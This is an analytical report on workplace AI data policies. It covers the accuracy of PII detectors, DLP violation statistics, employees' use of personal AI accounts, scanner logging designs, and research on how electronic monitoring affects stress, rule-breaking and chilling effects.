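Desai and colleagues report that SafeGPT has a precision of 92 percent and a recall of 87 percent, but their detailed results do not support these figures. In a test of personal-data detection on synthetic prompts, SafeGPT flagged no innocent prompts but missed 18 of 60 risky ones, a recall of 70 percent. Recall fell to 15 percent without the pattern rules, while removing the named-entity model made no difference.

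On synthetic workplace prompts, SafeGPT's precision was 40.5 percent and its recall 68.2 percent. These percentages imply a set of 50 prompts, in which SafeGPT flagged 15 of the 22 risky prompts and 22 of the 28 innocent ones. It was more likely to flag an innocent prompt than a risky one, so flagging prompts at random would have given higher precision on average.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in 2026, is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so it can check a prompt before it leaves the user's machine. It looks for eight kinds of data, including private names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 94 percent precision and 98 percent recall on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic test set in six languages. On passwords and keys in computer code, recall was 96.5 percent but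 precision fell to 75 percent. On SPY, a set of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, precision was 41 percent and recall was 80 percent.

Part of the drop on SPY comes from a difference in definitions. SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, so if the model correctly finds someone else's name, that counts as an error. After OpenAI trained the model further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, precision and recall both rose to 96 percent. A company could adapt the model to its own policy in the same way, but someone would first have to label examples, which would mean reading colleagues' prompts if the examples were real.

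Outside tests of the unmodified model gave lower scores. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 test sets and counted a detection as correct only if it marked exactly the right characters. On SPY's medical text, it found 82 percent of the personal details, but only 32 percent of its detections were correct. Uppala also compared detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1. On the same text, Privacy Filter scored 0.46 and Presidio, a widely used open-source detector from Microsoft, scored 0.27. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.70, but a company that used it as a scanner would send the unredacted prompts to OpenAI. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tested Privacy Filter on the 100 synthetic examples that come with it and reported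 62 percent precision and 63 percent recall. Nearly half of the false positives were dates.

| Detector and tester | Test text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT, own test | Synthetic prompts with personal data | 100% | 70% |
| SafeGPT, own test | Synthetic workplace prompts | 41% | 68% |
| Privacy Filter, OpenAI | PII-Masking-300k | 94% | 98% |
| Privacy Filter, OpenAI | Passwords and keys in code | 75% | 97% |
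| Privacy Filter, Uppala | SPY medical consultations | 32% | 82% |
| Privacy Filter, Uppala | SPY legal questions | 31% | 81% |
| Privacy Filter, Uppala | English financial documents | 64% | 49% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because SafeGPT's scores are based on whole prompts, OpenAI's on tokens and Uppala's on exact passages. But each tester's scores are much lower on text closer to office work than on tidy synthetic examples.

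A tool's average detection rate can also obscure how often it misses the most sensitive details. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test set, sorts personal details by sensitivity. Presidio found only 7 percent of the most sensitive ones, while GPT-4.1 found 74 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77 percent. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that about three quarters of Presidio's detections were wrong in mathematics tutoring sessions, where ordinary numbers look like identifiers.

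Detection is harder still in real conversations, because most contain no restricted data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to set each detector's threshold. By the paper's labels, only 0.41 percent of the conversations contain a phone number. At that base rate, if a detector had 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, 27 percent of its flags would be correct. The paper therefore compares detectors at much lower false positive rates, such as 0.25 percent, where 60 percent of flags would be correct at the same recall.

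A perfect score needs the same caution. *SurrogateShield* (2026) tests a replacement tool on 1,124 queries and reports that no labelled personal detail reached the AI provider. If the queries were a random sample of a company's prompts, this result would still be compatible with leaks in up to about 0.27 percent of all the company's prompts.

### Secrets without a format

Detectors do best on data with a regular format. Averaged over Uppala's test sets, Privacy Filter's F1 score was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. Even for phone numbers, it relies heavily on context. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92 percent of them when the preceding words indicated a phone number and 32 percent when the number appeared alone.

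It is also fairly easy to get around. Recall was 63 percent when the testers put odd spaces into the data and 67 percent when they spelled out digits as words. The model also did poorly when a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later.

Trade secrets and strategy have no regular form, and none of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers them. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, the model masks the names, email address, phone number, project file number and launch date in an email about a product launch. The masked version still reveals that the company has a launch scheduled and has revised the timeline for its second-quarter rollout, which may be what a competitor would most like to know.

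Whether a sentence is a trade secret often depends on facts outside it. "We are buying Brightwater in March" is confidential until the companies announce the deal and harmless afterwards. A detector therefore needs information about what the company is keeping secret and from whom. For this, SafeGPT compares prompts with a map of terms and relationships built from internal documents. Desai and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms on workplace prompts to that map, which flagged proprietary terms in harmless contexts. A simple keyword list caught all 22 risky prompts in that set, with 14 false alarms, but it would miss any secret whose name nobody had added.

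A language model that has been given the company's plans might do better. But the company would have to keep giving it up-to-date secrets, and the scanner would become a target for anyone who wanted to steal them.

### What 410 million violations measure

Companies that sell data loss prevention (DLP) software often publish how many violations it has found. Zscaler's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts 410,181,006 DLP policy violations involving ChatGPT. Zscaler's software inspects its customers' internet traffic, and the company's press release about the figure also recommends its own product. The report warns that "without effective DLP controls, the risk of exposure is immediate and real".

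A count like this shows how often the software matched something to a customer's rule. The same total could include about 20 million real breaches if 5 percent of the matches were real, or about 390 million if 95 percent were. The total leaves out every breach that the rules missed. It also includes attempts to share data, so some of the text may never have reached ChatGPT.

The increase is just as hard to interpret. CIO's *12 AI prompts that leak enterprise data* (2026), a promotional article, says the count rose by 99.3 percent in a year. But Zscaler's *ThreatLabz AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says the amount of data its customers sent to AI tools rose by 92.6 percent, so growth in traffic could explain most of the rise. Customers may also have added rules. The coding assistant Codeium had the second-highest count, with 242 million violations. It works by receiving source code, which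 Zscaler lists as a kind of sensitive data, so a broad rule against sharing code could count its normal use as a violation.

Organisations can learn more about what went wrong by following up the alerts. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), people working in critical infrastructure described incidents that their DLP or other monitoring had detected. One had seen "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT". They generally judged the incidents limited in severity and found no malicious intent. Many said staff had not known what counted as sensitive or which tools they were allowed to use, and several organisations responded with training.

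### Warnings at the moment of sending

If ignorance is the main problem, a warning may prevent a breach without anyone having to report it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested this on ten computer science students, who used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising text and drafting emails. The material contained names, social security numbers and other personal details, and the students didn't know the study was about privacy. In the first session, which had no warnings, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about protecting the data.

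In the second session, when a student pressed send, a panel listed the personal details it had found and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them vaguer. The detection ran inside the browser. Of the nine students who tried to send sensitive details for the main tasks, three anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it and one sent it all unchanged. Four also began to leave out some details before pressing send.

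The researchers designed the panel to ignore certain information, including health and financial details. Only one student looked for anything it had missed. Four others noticed or suspected that it had missed something but did nothing about it. A scanner with poor recall could therefore make people less careful with whatever it fails to flag. Students also differed in whose data they protected. One was more careful with her own contact details than with other people's, which is the opposite of what a rule on client data requires.

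The study was small, and the session with warnings always came second, so practice may explain some of the change. It also couldn't show whether people start to ignore a warning after seeing it every day. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, in which 45 frequent chatbot users installed a browser extension for two weeks. One of its 14 warning categories covered private information, but most concerned other problems, such as flattery and overconfidence in the chatbot's replies. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not clearly change.

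That extension would work poorly for enforcing an input restriction. Its warnings appear after the chatbot has replied, when the data has already been sent. It also sends each exchange to a second language model, by default from a different company, so an employee who pasted in client data would disclose it twice.

### Who sees what the scanner reads

A scanner must process every prompt it checks, but nobody has to keep the prompts afterward. In the previous section's example, the firm's detector flags 2,890 of 200,000 daily prompts. Depending on what the firm keeps, its security team can end up with very different records from the same detector.

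| Design | What the security team receives each day | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the device and stores nothing | Nothing | That the scanner was installed and switched on |
| Acts on the device and reports totals | The number of prompts scanned and flagged | An estimated breach rate for a group |
| Forwards flagged prompts with names | 2,890 prompts, 1,990 of them innocent | Which employees committed the breaches it caught |
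| Forwards every prompt with names | 200,000 prompts | The same, plus missed breaches if someone searches again later |

The first design can prevent breaches, but it leaves almost no evidence of compliance. A firm investigating a leak cannot tell whether the employee ignored a warning or the scanner missed the data, and an employee under suspicion has no record to support her. Reporting totals adds a good deal of evidence with little loss of privacy, although totals for a very small team could still point to one person. The firm can correct the share of flagged prompts for the detector's error rates if it has measured those rates on similar text.

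How much privacy Whistledown gives users depends on where it runs. When it runs on the user's device, only the user sees the original prompt. When it runs in a company gateway, the company sets the policy centrally and keeps a separate list for each user that links real names to pseudonyms. Anyone who could read an employee's list would learn whom that employee had been writing about, even if nobody had stored the prompts.

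PayPal's gateway falls between the extremes. It is designed to record who sent each request, which model answered and what it cost, and it logs DLP events separately. Recording only the type of data and the action taken is enough to count these events. If the events also included the matched text, the log would store the data the scanner is meant to protect.

The CIO article recommends that companies start by logging prompts without intervening, to find out what data is moving and where. This gives them a baseline but records what everyone types before the scanner protects anything. A random sample of a few thousand prompts, with names removed, would give much the same baseline.

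Forwarding every prompt gives the firm its strongest evidence about individuals, though that evidence excludes anything they type on their own phones. Forwarding amounts to pervasive monitoring if the scheme covers nearly all AI use.

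## Use through personal accounts and unapproved tools

Even a perfect scanner misses whatever employees type on their own phones. Coverage is the share of all AI use that passes through the point where checking happens, and it limits what any check can find:

share of breaches caught ≤ coverage × recall

The share of breaches caught equals the limit when breaches are as common in checked use as in unchecked use. If staff tend to break the rule where nobody is checking, the share caught is lower. It would exceed the limit only if they broke the rule more often in the checked tools. Someone trying to avoid detection can switch to another device or account, which lowers coverage, or reword the text, which lowers recall.

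The security company LayerX collects data on AI use through an extension in its customers' browsers. According to LayerX's *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (2025), 71.6 percent of requests to generative AI tools came from personal accounts and 28.4 percent from company accounts. If policy breaches followed the same split, a scanner with 90 percent recall that checked only company accounts would catch 0.284 × 0.9, or about 26 percent of them. Perfect recall would raise this to only 28 percent. A scanner with 50 percent recall would catch more breaches than either if it covered every account.

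How much AI use a check covers depends on where it runs. LayerX's browser extension counted personal accounts, so a scanner in the browser would cover much more than one in the company's AI account. Neither would cover private phones, which LayerX's figures leave out entirely. LayerX also says that nearly 90 percent of AI logins are invisible to organisations. That figure includes company accounts that staff open without the firm's central login system, and the extension can detect those too.

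### Pasted data and pasted secrets

LayerX sells the extension that collected the data, and its reports recommend controls like those it sells, including restrictions on personal accounts. The data come from its own customers, mostly medium and large companies, and LayerX does not say how many companies or users are included. Companies that buy such software may differ from others in how much their staff use AI and how strictly the company controls that use.

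LayerX's second report of 2025, the *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025*, says that 77 percent of employees paste data into AI tools, and that 22 percent of those paste personal or payment card data. It also says that only 45 percent of employees use AI, so the 77 percent must be a share of AI users. That would mean about 35 percent of all employees paste data of some kind, which might just be text from a public web page, and about 8 percent paste personal or card data.

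Some press reports blurred this difference. Underhill (2025), in *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, wrote that 77 percent of employees share sensitive company data and mixed in figures, including the 71.6 percent, from LayerX's earlier report. OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, repeats the error. TechRadar's *Watch out* kept the two percentages separate.

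The 8 percent is a share of people, not prompts, and some of their employers may have allowed them to paste such data, so even this figure is not a breach rate. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) reports that just over 6 percent of conversations contain sensitive data.

Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), published after Akamai bought LayerX, reports that 47.1 percent of conversations took place under personal identities. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters, again assuming that breaches follow the same split as use.

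| What LayerX's software counted | Share through personal accounts | Breaches that a scanner with 90% recall on company accounts would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to AI tools, first 2025 report | 71.6% | 26% |
| Access to AI tools, second 2025 report | 67% | 30% |
| Pastes into AI tools, second 2025 report | 82% | 16% |
| File uploads to AI tools, second 2025 report | 39% | 55% |
| AI conversations, 2026 report | 47.1% | 48% |

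The scanner would do far better on uploaded files than on pasted text. The apparent improvement by 2026 is harder to interpret, because LayerX had switched from counting requests to conversations and its customers may have changed. A company email address doesn't guarantee coverage either. Akamai's chart shows 14.4 percent of conversations under company identities ran on personal subscriptions. Excluding those conversations lowers coverage from 53 to 45 percent, and the scanner then catches 41 percent of breaches.

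### Who hides AI use, and why

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 32,000 workers across 47 countries. Among employees who used AI, 57 percent admitted to using it in non-transparent ways, such as not disclosing it or presenting its output as their own. About 48 percent had uploaded company information to a public AI tool, and 56 percent had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

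Other surveys give lower figures for concealment because they count only workers who hide their AI use from their managers. The Week's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025) describes a review by the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia, which cites several studies in which 21 to 27 percent of workers did this. The Melbourne figure would also include an employee who once presented a chatbot's paragraph as her own, even if her manager knew that she used AI.

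Managers sometimes know about unapproved AI use. In an August 2025 Cybernews survey of 1,003 employed Americans, reported by MarketingProfs, 59 percent said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved, and 57 percent said their direct manager knew about their unapproved use and supported it. A company can therefore have a rule that its managers don't enforce, and it may learn more by asking them than by scanning traffic.

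Many of the reasons people give for hiding AI use have little to do with data. In the Australian review, workers commonly said that using AI felt like cheating or that they feared seeming lazy. A survey reported in TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* found that a third of AI users would deliberately avoid telling their managers. About 30 percent cited restrictive policies or colleagues' reactions as reasons. Someone embarrassed about using AI may still use the company's account if only a scanner reads her prompts, but probably not if her manager reads them.

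Others use unapproved tools because they need them. In December 2023 and January 2024, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues surveyed 357 Swedish physicians who used AI (*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, 2026). The survey was not designed to study unauthorised use, but physicians described it in their free-text answers. They mainly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts and private devices, for second opinions on diagnoses, paperwork and keeping up with research. Some said it made up for gaps in their hospital's own systems. The survey cannot show how common this is, because it excluded physicians who did not use AI.

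The need can be stronger for people with disabilities, who may work more slowly than their colleagues if they obey a ban on AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom used AI secretly because their companies had banned it. One described having to find and read a chat message during a meeting while colleagues waited.

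### Whether bans push use out of sight

Security companies often argue that bans make employees hide their AI use. In Goldman's article, an executive at the software company Ivanti said that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it completely from management, and warned against teaching employees to get better at hiding it. The figure does not show that bans cause the hiding.

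In the Melbourne survey, 67 percent of employees who said their organisation banned generative AI reported uploading sensitive information or otherwise breaking policy, compared with 56 percent where the employer had a policy guiding its use and 33 percent where it had none. Part of this gap arises because employees whose company has no AI policy have no such policy to break. Breaches may also lead to bans. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A survey taken afterwards would have found both a ban and past breaches at Samsung, even though the breaches came first.

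Italy provides better evidence because researchers could compare behaviour before and after a ban. On 1 April 2023, the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. They found that interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks, and use of one such tool, rose significantly after the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that searches for these tools returned to their earlier level when the ban ended, which makes it less likely that the rise was a coincidence.

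Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their output did not clearly change, nor did the output of users who listed no organisation. The recovery may mean that programmers found a way back to ChatGPT or that they learned to manage without it.

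*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of the same ban, notes that many organisations forbid circumvention tools on their own devices and networks. People may therefore have used these tools mainly on private devices and at home, where employers could see least. However, search data cannot show how many searchers were employees or whether they entered restricted data. The ban was also national, and an employer's ban might shift less use to private devices, because staff could lose their jobs for ignoring it, or more, because ChatGPT would still work normally on their phones.

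The evidence that monitoring drives use out of sight is mostly anecdotal. Deel, which sells human resources software, quotes a cybersecurity consultant whose client banned ChatGPT for its engineers and backed the ban with monitoring. About six weeks later, the consultant's team traced AI-generated design documents to three engineers. The ban did not stop everyone, but without a count of AI use beforehand, there is no way to tell how much use it stopped or moved elsewhere. Monitoring may also make staff more willing to break rules in general, which is a separate effect from moving AI use to another device.

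### Supplying an approved tool

An employer can also try to raise coverage by giving staff a tool good enough that they have little reason to use another. Figures from Netskope, a security company that inspects its customers' internet traffic, seem to support this. Over about a year, the share of AI users on personal apps fell from 78 to 47 percent, while the share on accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25 to 62 percent. The share who used both rose from 4 to 9 percent, which Netskope takes as a sign that approved tools still lack some convenience or features that people want.

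However, the number of people using personal apps probably grew, because Netskope says that the number of AI users in the average organisation roughly tripled over the same period. If an organisation began with 100 AI users, 78 of them would have used personal apps. A year later, 141 of its 300 AI users (47 percent) would have done so.

The European figures in Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* show a similar pattern. The share of people using AI applications rose from 35 to 65 percent, while the share using personal accounts fell from 79 to 43 percent. If the personal-account figures are percentages of AI users, about 28 percent of all staff used personal accounts in both years. The share using managed accounts rose from about 10 to 47 percent of all staff. Approved tools therefore seem to have attracted many new users without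 reducing the number using personal accounts.

These comparisons are rough because they combine averages across many organisations. Some employers also tightened their controls while supplying tools, so the figures don't show the separate effect of each. And if an employee moved her personal AI use from her work computer to her phone, Netskope would record this as a decline.

Netskope also says blocking unwanted apps has been very effective. It points out that the number of AI apps it tracks rose fivefold to more than 1,600, while the average organisation went from using six apps to eight. But most of the new apps may never have attracted much interest. In LayerX's first report, five apps accounted for 86 percent of AI use.

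Usage logs for an approved tool can show that staff use it, but not that they have stopped using others. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes one such tool, which an American children's hospital launched in November 2023 so that staff could enter patients' information in a secure environment. The Critter Depot, an online pet retailer with 20 employees, moved its staff to a monitored company ChatGPT account after some had uploaded company documents to personal accounts. Its chief engagement officer told Deel that the company has no way of knowing what employees upload from their own devices.

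Staff may keep using unapproved tools if an approved one arrives late. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a commentary on the Swedish study, Rader and Brownstein (2026) write that physicians are adopting AI tools faster than health systems can evaluate them, and argue for faster decisions with transparent governance. Staff also need to know that an approved tool exists. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 34 percent of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21 percent had ever received a warning about AI policy. In the same survey, 78 percent of executives wanted to discipline unapproved use.

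### Accepting some loss of coverage

A company may reasonably decide not to track down every private account, because many leaks come from people doing ordinary work without trying to hide it. Akamai cites press reports that a US official accidentally put internal documents from the country's cybersecurity agency into a public AI system during routine work. Careless employees tend to use whatever tool is handy, so a scanner on the company's tools could catch many of their breaches, even if it would rarely catch someone determined to avoid it.

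Suppose 80 percent of breaches are careless, and 90 percent of careless breaches but only 10 percent of deliberate ones happen in the company's tools. The checkpoint then covers 74 percent of all breaches, and a scanner with 90 percent recall catches about 67 percent. Raising that figure much further would mean inspecting private phones, which would seriously intrude on people's privacy, mostly to catch a small number of people who could switch devices again. In the survey Fortune reports, 62 percent of executives also said that the risk of unapproved AI was overstated compared with the risk of not using AI at all.

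This argument depends on careless employees using the company's tools. If a personal account is already open in the browser, they are likely to use that instead, and the example's 90 percent would be far too high. The remaining breaches can also be expensive. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which one in five organisations had suffered a breach due to unapproved AI. Breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with high levels of such use, though these may have had weaker security in other ways.

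Gaps in coverage also distort the compliance rate. Suppose staff commit 1,000 breaches a day, 530 of them in company accounts, where a scanner with 90 percent recall flags 477. The firm starts disciplining people, and 300 of those 530 breaches move to private phones. The scanner now flags 207, a fall of 57 percent, although staff are breaking the rule as often as before. An anonymous survey on how much of their AI use takes place outside company accounts could reveal the shift, provided that staff trust it enough to answer honestly.

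## How monitoring changes what people do and ask

An employee who knows that her firm scans prompts may stop pasting client letters into the chatbot. She may also stop asking it things that the policy allows, such as how to word a complaint about her manager. The firm wants fewer breaches, but deterring permitted questions is a harm that it can't detect by counting breaches. Researchers have barely measured either effect for AI policies. Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of workplace monitoring and from studies of what people look up online.

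### Stress and performance

In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled decades of research on electronic monitoring at work, covering 94 samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring was associated with more stress, whatever form it took, but workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. In Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, Ravid says monitoring fails to improve performance partly because some employees find workarounds, such as tapping the keyboard occasionally while reading a book at lunch.

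*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and looked at four outcomes. One was counterproductive behaviour, meaning deliberately violating an organisation's norms, such as by working slowly or wasting its resources.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) | Monitored staff above the median | Other staff above the median |
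|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 45% | 55% |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The last two columns show what the correlations would mean at an imaginary firm that monitors half its staff. If monitoring were unrelated to stress, half of each group would be more stressed than the median employee. With a correlation of 0.11, the share is 55.5 percent among monitored staff and 44.5 percent among the rest. These differences are small but could still affect many people in a large company.

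The results also vary widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour averages 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misbehaviour in more than a quarter of settings. An employer therefore can't tell from the average what would happen in its own offices.

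It is also uncertain how much of the counterproductive behaviour is caused by monitoring. Only one of the studies took place in a laboratory, and all relied on employees' reports about themselves or their coworkers. A firm may install cameras because it has a theft problem, in which case monitoring would be correlated with misbehaviour even if the cameras reduced theft. Employees who resent their employer may also be quicker to notice monitoring and more willing to admit to slacking.

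The correlation between monitoring and stress was zero in laboratory studies, where researchers usually decide at random whom to monitor, and 0.16 in field studies. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. Some of the experiments were mild; in one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But field studies may overstate the effect, because many took place in call centres, where the work may be stressful even without monitoring.

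*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a draft of Ravid's analysis, covered 73 samples and found that monitored people did their main tasks slightly better, with a correlation of 0.11. The published version added 21 samples and found no evidence of better performance. Simply counting studies makes monitoring look more effective. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) lists nine studies in which monitoring improved performance, four in which it harmed performance and seven in which it had no effect. But such a count gives a study of 50 people as much weight as one of 5,000, and it ignores the size of each effect.

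Neither team's average applies well to rules on what people may enter into an AI tool. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and most of the research concerns how fast or how well people work. Siegel and colleagues also excluded hospital studies that monitored handwashing electronically, because handwashing is a single, well-defined behaviour. Keeping client data out of a chatbot is fairly well defined too, so the excluded studies may be more relevant here than many of those they included.

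*Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024), a later review by one of Siegel's co-authors, also finds no overall effect on performance and small links between monitoring and both strain and worse attitudes. König suggests the effects may be small because monitoring affects people in opposite ways at once. Studies of rule-breaking do find effects in both directions.

### Studies of rule-breaking

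*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article by Bonner, Thiel and colleagues, describes two studies of rule-breaking. The researchers surveyed more than 100 employees across the United States. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

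Since a survey could show only a correlation, the researchers then ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. Those told about the surveillance cheated more. The researchers' explanation is that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. Someone who thinks her employer has taken charge of keeping her honest may try less hard to be honest herself.

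The experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey, but it measured behavior over a short series of tasks, not over months in a job. These studies also don't independently confirm the 0.09 correlation in the table, because Siegel and colleagues included Thiel's research in their analysis.

Field studies have found that monitoring can reduce misconduct. In 2002 Daniel Nagin and colleagues published an experiment with telemarketers who asked people to pledge money and earned bonuses for exceeding their targets. A caller could cheat by recording a pledge that nobody had made. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the company deducted unconfirmed pledges, or "bad calls", from each caller's total every week. During the experiment, cheating went up when the company told callers about fewer bad calls than it had found, which made its checks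 seem weaker than they were.

Many callers, however, did not cheat more when they seemed likely to get away with it. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the results, those who did tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. Becker's simple model of deterrence therefore fitted only some of the workforce.

In 2015, Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied theft in 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that had installed software to find signs of staff theft in sales records. The firms had installed it at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in restaurants that had just adopted it with changes elsewhere over the same weeks. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour, not because dishonest staff left. The firms chose when to adopt the software, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised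 experiment, but it covers real jobs and uses sales records instead of confessions.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of monitoring depends on how closely it targets the misconduct being measured. The restaurant software looked for theft, and the telemarketing company checked for false pledges and docked bonuses when it found them. The 2022 survey covered employees under various kinds of monitoring and asked about a wide range of misbehaviour, much of which the monitoring may never have detected. Monitoring could deter the acts it is likely to catch and still make people less conscientious about everything else. Bonner and colleagues accept that it can deter specific acts such as restaurant theft.

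An experiment with students supports part of this explanation. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored the quality of some students' work, but not their punctuality or whether they stole. Quality improved only when mistakes carried harsh penalties. Punctuality fell substantially whatever the penalty, and theft did not change, at about 10 percent of students. Something similar may have happened to American truck drivers. *Scientific American* cites a 2020 study in which electronically monitored drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash.

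The effect of monitoring may also depend on whether people feel fairly treated. In the call centres, the employees who took advantage of weaker checks were mostly those who felt badly treated. According to Starling's summary of *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, employees who feel fairly treated are less likely to lose their sense of responsibility under surveillance. An employer with a resentful workforce might therefore see more cheating if it relaxed its checks and less personal responsibility if it tightened them. Either change would probably have less effect if staff generally trust the employer.

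None of these studies tests a restriction on what people enter into an AI tool. A telemarketer who invents a pledge knows that it is false and earns money from it, but many employees who paste restricted data into a chatbot do not realise that they are breaking a rule, so a higher chance of detection would not deter them. In the previous section's example, 80 percent of breaches are careless. Deterring all of the other 20 percent would still leave most breaches in place, unless announcing the checks also taught people the rule.

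Careless breaches could become more common if employees feel less responsible for preventing them. An employee who believes that the scanner will stop any client data may no longer read through a document before pasting it. The small study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, in which some students let a privacy panel's omissions pass, hints at this. If a scanner catches 90 percent of breaches, staff would have to attempt ten times as many as before for the same number to get through. If it catches 50 percent, they would have to attempt only twice as many.

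### Lawful reading after the 2013 disclosures

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful and permitted activity because they think someone is watching. It is hard to measure because the evidence is what people did not do. Two studies used a sudden change in what people knew about surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was collecting data from major internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, so any change in behaviour that June would have come from people learning about it.

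Jonathon Penney's study, published in 2016, used the public counts of visits to Wikipedia. He chose 48 English-language articles on subjects related to terrorism, which readers might fear would attract the government's attention, and followed their monthly traffic for 32 months, from January 2012 to August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend before an event and allows both the level and the slope to change afterwards:

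views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the event

Here b is the trend before June 2013. The variable "after" switches from 0 to 1 at the disclosures, so c is the sudden change in traffic, and d is the change in the trend from then on. Penney found a sudden drop of between 20 and 30 percent, depending on the calculation. The trend also turned from rising to falling, which suggests that the effect lasted.

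The main weakness of this design is that other events around the same time can look like effects of the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 drew attention to terrorism, and traffic to articles about terrorism would have fallen as that interest faded even if Snowden had leaked nothing. Penney compared these articles with others on less sensitive subjects, so a general decline in Wikipedia traffic is an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out fading interest in terrorism. The counts also don't show who the readers were or which country they lived in.

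Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. An early version of their paper covered 282 search terms in eleven countries, and a later one covered the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be if family or friends found out. They then compared the change in searches for sensitive terms with the change for harmless ones, to remove any rise or fall that affected all searches alike. Their search terms also covered many subjects besides terrorism.

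After the disclosures about NSA surveillance, searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell, although the NSA was unlikely to care about most of them. If the disclosures caused this, people avoided topics that the surveillance probably didn't target. Similarly, if an employer announces that it will scan for client data, staff might stop asking AI about their health.

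Google's figures limit what this study can show. Google Trends reports how popular a term is relative to other searches, not how many people searched for it. It could also show a fall if people switched to another search engine, even if they looked up the same things there. Similarly, if an employee asked her question on her own phone instead of a work device, the firm would lose some coverage, but she would still get an answer.

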